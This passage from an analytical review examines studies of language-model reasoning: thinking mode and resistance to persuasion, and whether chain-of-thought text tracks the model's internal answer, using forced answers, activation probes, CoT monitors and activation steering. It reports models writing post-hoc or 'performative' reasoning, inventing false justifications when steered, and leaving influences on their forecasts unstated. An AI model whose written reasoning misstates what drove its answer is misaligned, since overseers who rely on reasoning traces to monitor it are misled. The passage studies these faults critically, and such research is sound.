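Conversation also worsened judgements about medical urgency. Even when the simulated patient reported symptoms accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower than in the passive version. The two largest models had no clear loss. All seven are instruction-tuned and gave their verdicts without written reasoning, so the results don't show whether reasoning would correct these faults.

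### Thinking mode and persuasion

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested language models with thinking turned on and off. They had the models try to talk each other out of correct answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They told the persuading model to assume a wrong answer was true and argue for it. The other model then read the question and the argument and chose an option. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which it chose that wrong answer.

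Three of the models the researchers tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, can run with thinking on or off. When the persuader sent only its argument, turning on thinking in the model that received it lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points. When persuaders in thinking mode also sent the reasoning they had written beforehand, the reduction was 10.4 points. Sending the reasoning made those persuaders about 21 points more successful on average, so there was more persuasion to prevent, and the larger reduction doesn't necessarily mean that thinking protected models better.

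Zhao and colleagues used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the persuader always argued for a wrong option. A model that ignored every objection would therefore have had a perfect score.

The prompt also omitted the model's first answer, so the model had no earlier statement to defend. Thinking may have helped simply by letting it solve the problem again, this time with a misleading argument in the prompt. If so, the result is weak evidence about attachment to an answer. It does suggest that thinking should help when the model can work out the right answer, since it would then reject bad objections and accept good ones. If its reasoning led back to the same mistake, it would reject the good ones.

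Step-by-step reasoning can also lead a model to accept a bad argument. On a question about which animals' influenza viruses have caused most pandemics, a persuader argued that the answer was humans, since a virus must adapt to people before it can spread among them. The other model repeated this argument in its reasoning, shifted from where the viruses came from to what makes an outbreak a pandemic, and settled on humans.

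The most useful experiment for judging objections tested what makes a message persuasive. Hunyuan-7B, with thinking on, tried to persuade Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no thinking mode. The researchers replaced Hunyuan's reasoning with other text and left its argument in place:

| Text sent with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
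| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding is as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change the model's belief. But it raised the persuasion rate by 16 points. Repeating the conclusion also adds no evidence, yet it persuaded the model more often than real reasoning did. Content still had some effect on the model, because persuasion succeeded less often with Gemini's reasoning, which may have contradicted Hunyuan's argument, than with no reasoning.

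Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment on one model with its thinking turned on and off, which would have directly tested discrimination. If thinking reduced the effect of padding but not of a sound argument, it would be helping the model distinguish between messages, not just making it less responsive to all of them.

Their other results are weaker evidence. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts made models without a thinking mode slightly harder to persuade. But the standard prompt required only a single letter as the answer, and if that instruction stayed in place, the models may have reasoned very little.

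On matters of opinion, the researchers measured how far a model moved towards the persuader's position on a five-point scale, with a score of 1 meaning it moved all the way. When Qwen 2.5 7B was the persuader, Hunyuan-7B moved 0.53 with thinking on and 0.87 with it off. Zhao and colleagues cite this pair as evidence of resistance, but the difference was at most 0.04 with the other three persuaders (0.86 against 0.90, 0.87 against 0.90, and 0.79 in both modes). It's also unclear how far the model should have moved, because there is no correct answer or likelihood ratio to compare against.

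A warning in the prompt also reduced persuasion. It instructed the model to find misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the other participant's message and explain why they shouldn't affect its answer. That instruction would make a model more likely to reject a good correction too, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it can suppress useful belief updating.

### Better judgement or more resistance

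Judging whether thinking improves discrimination requires both good and bad objections. With invented figures, two models could have the same fall in persuasion for very different reasons:

| Share of answers that change | Thinking off | Thinking adds only resistance | Thinking adds discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, good objection | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| Right answer, bad objection | 40% | 30% | 30% |
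| Difference | 20 points | 20 points | 35 points |

Zhao and colleagues measured only the second row, where the two kinds of thinking look identical. Their results support the claim that thinking makes models harder to talk out of correct answers, but they can't show whether it makes models better at recognising when they are wrong.

Evidence from outside conversation is mixed. In DERELAB, thinking made Qwen3-32B less likely to stick to outdated answers and better at ignoring irrelevant facts. Thinking therefore helped the model tell when to revise, but the new messages were plain facts that it could check against stated rules. In Shen and Yao's tests, models kept many wrong first answers even after reasoning, and thinking didn't help models spot the impossible statistics in *Trust, but Don't Verify*.

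Thinking therefore probably helps a model tell good objections from bad ones when it can check them by calculation or against known rules. When an objection is an opinion or depends on a fact the model doesn't know, the evidence supports only the claim that thinking makes the model more resistant to bad arguments. A small change to the persuasion experiment could test whether thinking also affects how readily the model accepts good arguments. The persuader would argue for the correct answer to questions the model first gets wrong, and the experimenters would compare how often the model accepts the correction with thinking on and off.

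## Whether the model's internal answer changes when the text says it does

Comparing a model's answers before and after it reasons shows whether the answer changed, but not when. A model might write two pages on a diagnosis, go through every possible cause, and name one in the last paragraph. If the reasoning produced that diagnosis, the answer the model was most likely to give should have changed as it wrote, rather than being settled before the first word.

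Researchers look for changes in the model's internal answer in three ways. They stop the reasoning at successive points and have the model answer, read the likely answer from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing each token), or edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Stopping and editing the text

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the stopping and editing tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut off each piece before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model each time for the single most likely answer. They counted how often this answer matched the one given after the full text.

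In the editing test, another model rewrote one sentence of the original model's reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an answer option, and chose 4.67%.

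The "change" columns below give the area over the curve, which is roughly the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over all cut-off points or all places where a mistake was inserted.

| Test set | Change when cut short | Change after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
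| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The answers depended heavily on the text in algebra but hardly at all in school science. On LogiQA, answers often changed during the reasoning, but accuracy rose by only one point, so almost as many answers must have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

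Lanham and colleagues point out that an early answer doesn't make the text unfaithful. A model can arrive at the answer immediately and then correctly explain why it is right. *Drop the Act* (2026) therefore separates three questions: whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, whether its premises support the answer, and whether the written steps caused it. Forcing the model to answer early addresses only the first question.

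### Answers the model hasn't settled on

A forced answer may also be a placeholder, because the model has to respond even if it has no answer yet. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) measured how often this happens by having a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solve 500 mathematics problems three times each and forcing an answer every 64 tokens.

In 1,477 of the 1,500 runs, the model at some point gave the same forced answer three times in a row without hedging. The first answer to pass this test was right 50.5% of the time, while answers from completed runs were right 90.7% of the time. In 736 runs, the model repeatedly gave an answer that it later abandoned. One run gave 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

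Mo and colleagues also worded the request for an answer in two ways at the same cut-off point, using two models and three sets of problems. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but only 16% of the time in the final third. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, both wordings should have produced it. These problems had open-ended answers, so two unrelated guesses would rarely match. On a four-option question they would match about a quarter of the time, which makes placeholders harder to spot.

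### Two imagined trajectories

Suppose a model has to choose among four diagnoses and ends on B in two different runs. A researcher forces an answer at five points and records the probability of B:

| Share of the reasoning written | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Real update | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Halfway through each run, the model writes that it should reconsider. In the first run, the probability it assigns to B does not change. In the second, the model takes into account that the patient has just returned from the tropics, and the probability jumps from 0.25 to 0.85.

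That jump multiplies the odds by 17. It is coherent only if such a trip is about 17 times as common among patients with B as among patients with the other three conditions. The trajectory shows that the passage about travel had an effect, but not whether the effect was the right size.

We can learn little about either run from the last column. By then the model has written that the answer is B, and it will repeat B however uncertain it was before. The researcher also chose to track B after seeing where the runs ended, so both lines were bound to finish high.

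The first row doesn't prove rationalisation either. A model that starts at 0.93 and actually checks B against the record will usually still favour B afterwards, so its probability will stay just as flat. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by editing a line of the reasoning so that the check fails. If the probability of B then drops to 0.40, the check was capable of changing the answer. If it stays at 0.93, either the check didn't affect the answer or the model detected the edit.

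### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked answers through the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They used four-option questions from two datasets. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and the harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that often need several steps.

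Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's final choice in three ways at each point in the reasoning. They forced the model to answer at that point, applied a probe to the activations for everything written so far, and gave the partial text to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor named the option the model seemed to be heading for or replied "N/A". If the probe and the forced answer predict the final choice much better than the monitor does, the model has a readable answer that it hasn't yet written down. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

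On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched them only later. On the hard ones, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues quantified this by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the text. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became readable inside the model.

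| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between the text and the internal answer is still about half as large on hard questions as on easy ones, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that the text reflects the model's current answer.

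These results support both sides of the debate about reasoning, and the writing seems to contribute more when the model knows less at the start. On easy questions, the model wrote much of the text after it had an answer, as one would expect if reasoning defends a conclusion. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave over 90% to the same option throughout. On hard questions, the model formed its answer as it wrote, as one would expect if reasoning helps it calculate. Model size also mattered. Even on the easy questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text.

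The size of the gap on easy questions depends partly on the monitor's instructions, which were to avoid solving the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The label "performative" also covers honest checking, which these measures can't distinguish from performance. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident, which cut token use on the easy questions by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the skipped text was therefore not needed to get the answer right, though a little of it probably caught mistakes.

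### What the probe reads

The probe learned to predict the model's final choice, which can differ from its current internal answer. If a model tends to start with A on a certain kind of question and then switch to B, a good probe will learn to predict B from the beginning and miss a real change in the internal answer.

A probe might also compute the answer itself from facts represented in the activations. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained a second probe on random labels. It scored 28%, close to chance, while the original probe scored 88% on DeepSeek-R1. But random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so the second probe would have failed even if probes can compute answers. The forced answers support the main finding better because the model produces them itself.

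### Written changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "actually" and appear to change course. Boppana and colleagues report in their abstract that these apparent changes occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. If so, the text would be a good guide to when a model is really revising its beliefs.

Their figures show a weaker relationship. They separated the responses in which the probe started at 90% or more and never fell below that level, and had the monitor count backtracks, sudden realisations and reconsiderations:

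| Expressed changes of mind per step, easy questions | Confident throughout | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.053 | 0.096 |

At these rates, a 50-step response from DeepSeek-R1 would contain one such moment if the probe was confident throughout and about two otherwise. These moments are more common in the second group of responses, but they don't occur "almost exclusively" there. That group also includes responses where the probe's confidence stayed low, so not all of them involve large shifts.

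The timing is even less clear. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20% in the probe's leading probability and checked the next ten steps for an expressed change of mind. For DeepSeek-R1 on easy questions, these changes were twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one, but on hard questions there was no such link. For GPT-OSS-120B, the expressed change seemed to come before the jump. The results for both models varied with the chosen thresholds, and the researchers conclude that there was no consistent local relationship between jumps and expressed changes of mind.

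Individual responses can still match the ideal closely. One question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first applied Python 2 rules, and the probe's confidence in the matching option rose to 90%. At step 38, the text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

### Pushing the internal answer

Readable information isn't necessarily information the model uses. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted.

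Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sport. A probe read the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time. On logic, the figure was only 69% to 88%. Reasoning also helped some models most on logic, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%.

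Cox and colleagues then took the average difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" and added it to the model's activations while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. In one case, shifting the activations towards "yes" made the model accept an implausible sentence about sport, which it justified by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it wrote true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

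This shows that pushing a model towards an answer can make it give false reasons for that answer. The researchers applied the push at every token, including those of the final answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's initial leaning normally has the same effect. When they repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, the answers rarely changed.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a similar effect in three model families. Near the end of each option in the prompt, the models form an internal signal of how correct that option seems. Shifting this signal towards an option makes the model invent reasoning to support it. The study found less of this after-the-fact reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which fits the difference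 between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*.

Other interventions have had mixed success. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the direction associated with the answer changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases. In Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read the carried digits in an addition problem, but changing those digits inside the model rarely had the intended effect. One method produced the exact predicted sum in 12.5% of cases at best, and another never did. The model may store the carry in a more complicated form than the methods allowed for.

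Edits to the text also show that an early answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in no more than 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations. But when they replaced it with reasoning for the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models didn't need the original reasoning to reach those answers, so a changed answer shows that the text can influence the model, but not that the original reasoning produced the original answer.

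### Which steps change the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step without forcing an answer. They let a model continue from the same point 50 times and calculated the share of continuations that ended in a given answer. They call this share the value of the text so far, and the change in value after a step the step's advantage.

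In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, but the chance of reaching its eventual answer stayed the same. Later it expressed nearly the same doubt, writing that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Such steps are rare. In Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, about 2% of steps clearly changed the value by more than 10 percentage points, and the share was lower with thinking on. They are also hard to recognise from the text. Du and colleagues trained other models to find them and checked the 0.5% of steps those models rated highest. These picks were correct 55% to 60% of the time in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% of the time in solutions that ended in the right answer, where measurement noise would have allowed about 72%. So a reader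 who takes every "wait" as a revision will be wrong most of the time, at least when a model is solving mathematics problems correctly.

With thinking on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But a model that reliably does long addition on paper will also have a near-100% chance of ending correctly at the start, even if it can't state the sum without working it out. Du and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a step can be logically necessary without raising the chance of a correct answer. Making the model answer before the first step would show which of these problems it had already solved.

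This method can't detect entrenchment in the sense of He and colleagues either. If *V*(*s*) is the chance of a correct answer from text *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the chance after adding step *a*, then

$$E_a[Q(s,a)-V(s)]=0$$

The equation holds for every model, because *V*(*s*) averages over all the steps the model might write next. Even a model whose reasoning always ends at its first guess would satisfy it. Resampling can show which step settled the outcome, but not whether the model's confidence was justified.

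### When the evidence itself changes

In almost all of these experiments, the model receives no new facts along the way. Du and colleagues came closer to testing new information when they gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral disputes with and without a cue suggesting a verdict. The cue raised agreement with that verdict from 37% to 95% and reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. The cue evidently settled most answers before the model wrote anything, so the model usually would not have updated further while writing, even if its text mentioned the cue.

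Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, changed the factual evidence given to a forecasting model based on Qwen3-8B, which reads news articles before making a prediction. They removed one article at a time across 354 questions, for a total of 1,303 removals. For each version, they averaged the model's stated probability over three runs.

The probability shifted by more than 5 points after 460 of the removals. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning differed from the original no more than repeated runs on the original prompt differed from each other. A probe trained to predict whether the forecast was correct tracked the shifts better than the text did (correlation of 0.57 versus 0.22).

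That comparison is somewhat biased against the text. The probe's figure includes another 489 cases in which Sarfati and colleagues added a fabricated article, while the text's figure covers only the removals. They also measured changes in the text by counting shared words and characters, so text that accurately reports an update by changing a single number could still appear unchanged.

With the fabricated articles, by contrast, the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. The text was therefore usually an accurate record of what had influenced the forecast, but the revision was poor because the model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

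Sarfati and colleagues also forced a larger version of the model to answer before it reasoned. On 67% of questions, the forced answer matched the one the model gave after reasoning, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time. The correct answer was usually missing from the model's early candidates, so the low correction rate may be due to a lack of knowledge rather than entrenchment.

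Even this study compares separate runs, with the evidence fixed before each one begins. Wu and colleagues inserted facts in the middle of reasoning, but scored the final answers and didn't track the internal ones. Sobotka and colleagues tracked internal beliefs as new moves arrived in a game, but before the model had written any reasoning.

Whether a flat trajectory is a failure depends on whether new evidence arrives. Thinking alone shouldn't move a coherent model's belief in a predictable direction, so a model that starts with a well-founded 0.93 and stays there has made no error, even if much of its text is unnecessary. But if a test result with a likelihood ratio of 4 arrives halfway through, a model that stays at 0.30 has failed to update. A coherent model's belief would jump to 0.63 when the result arrives, whether or not the earlier text had changed it.
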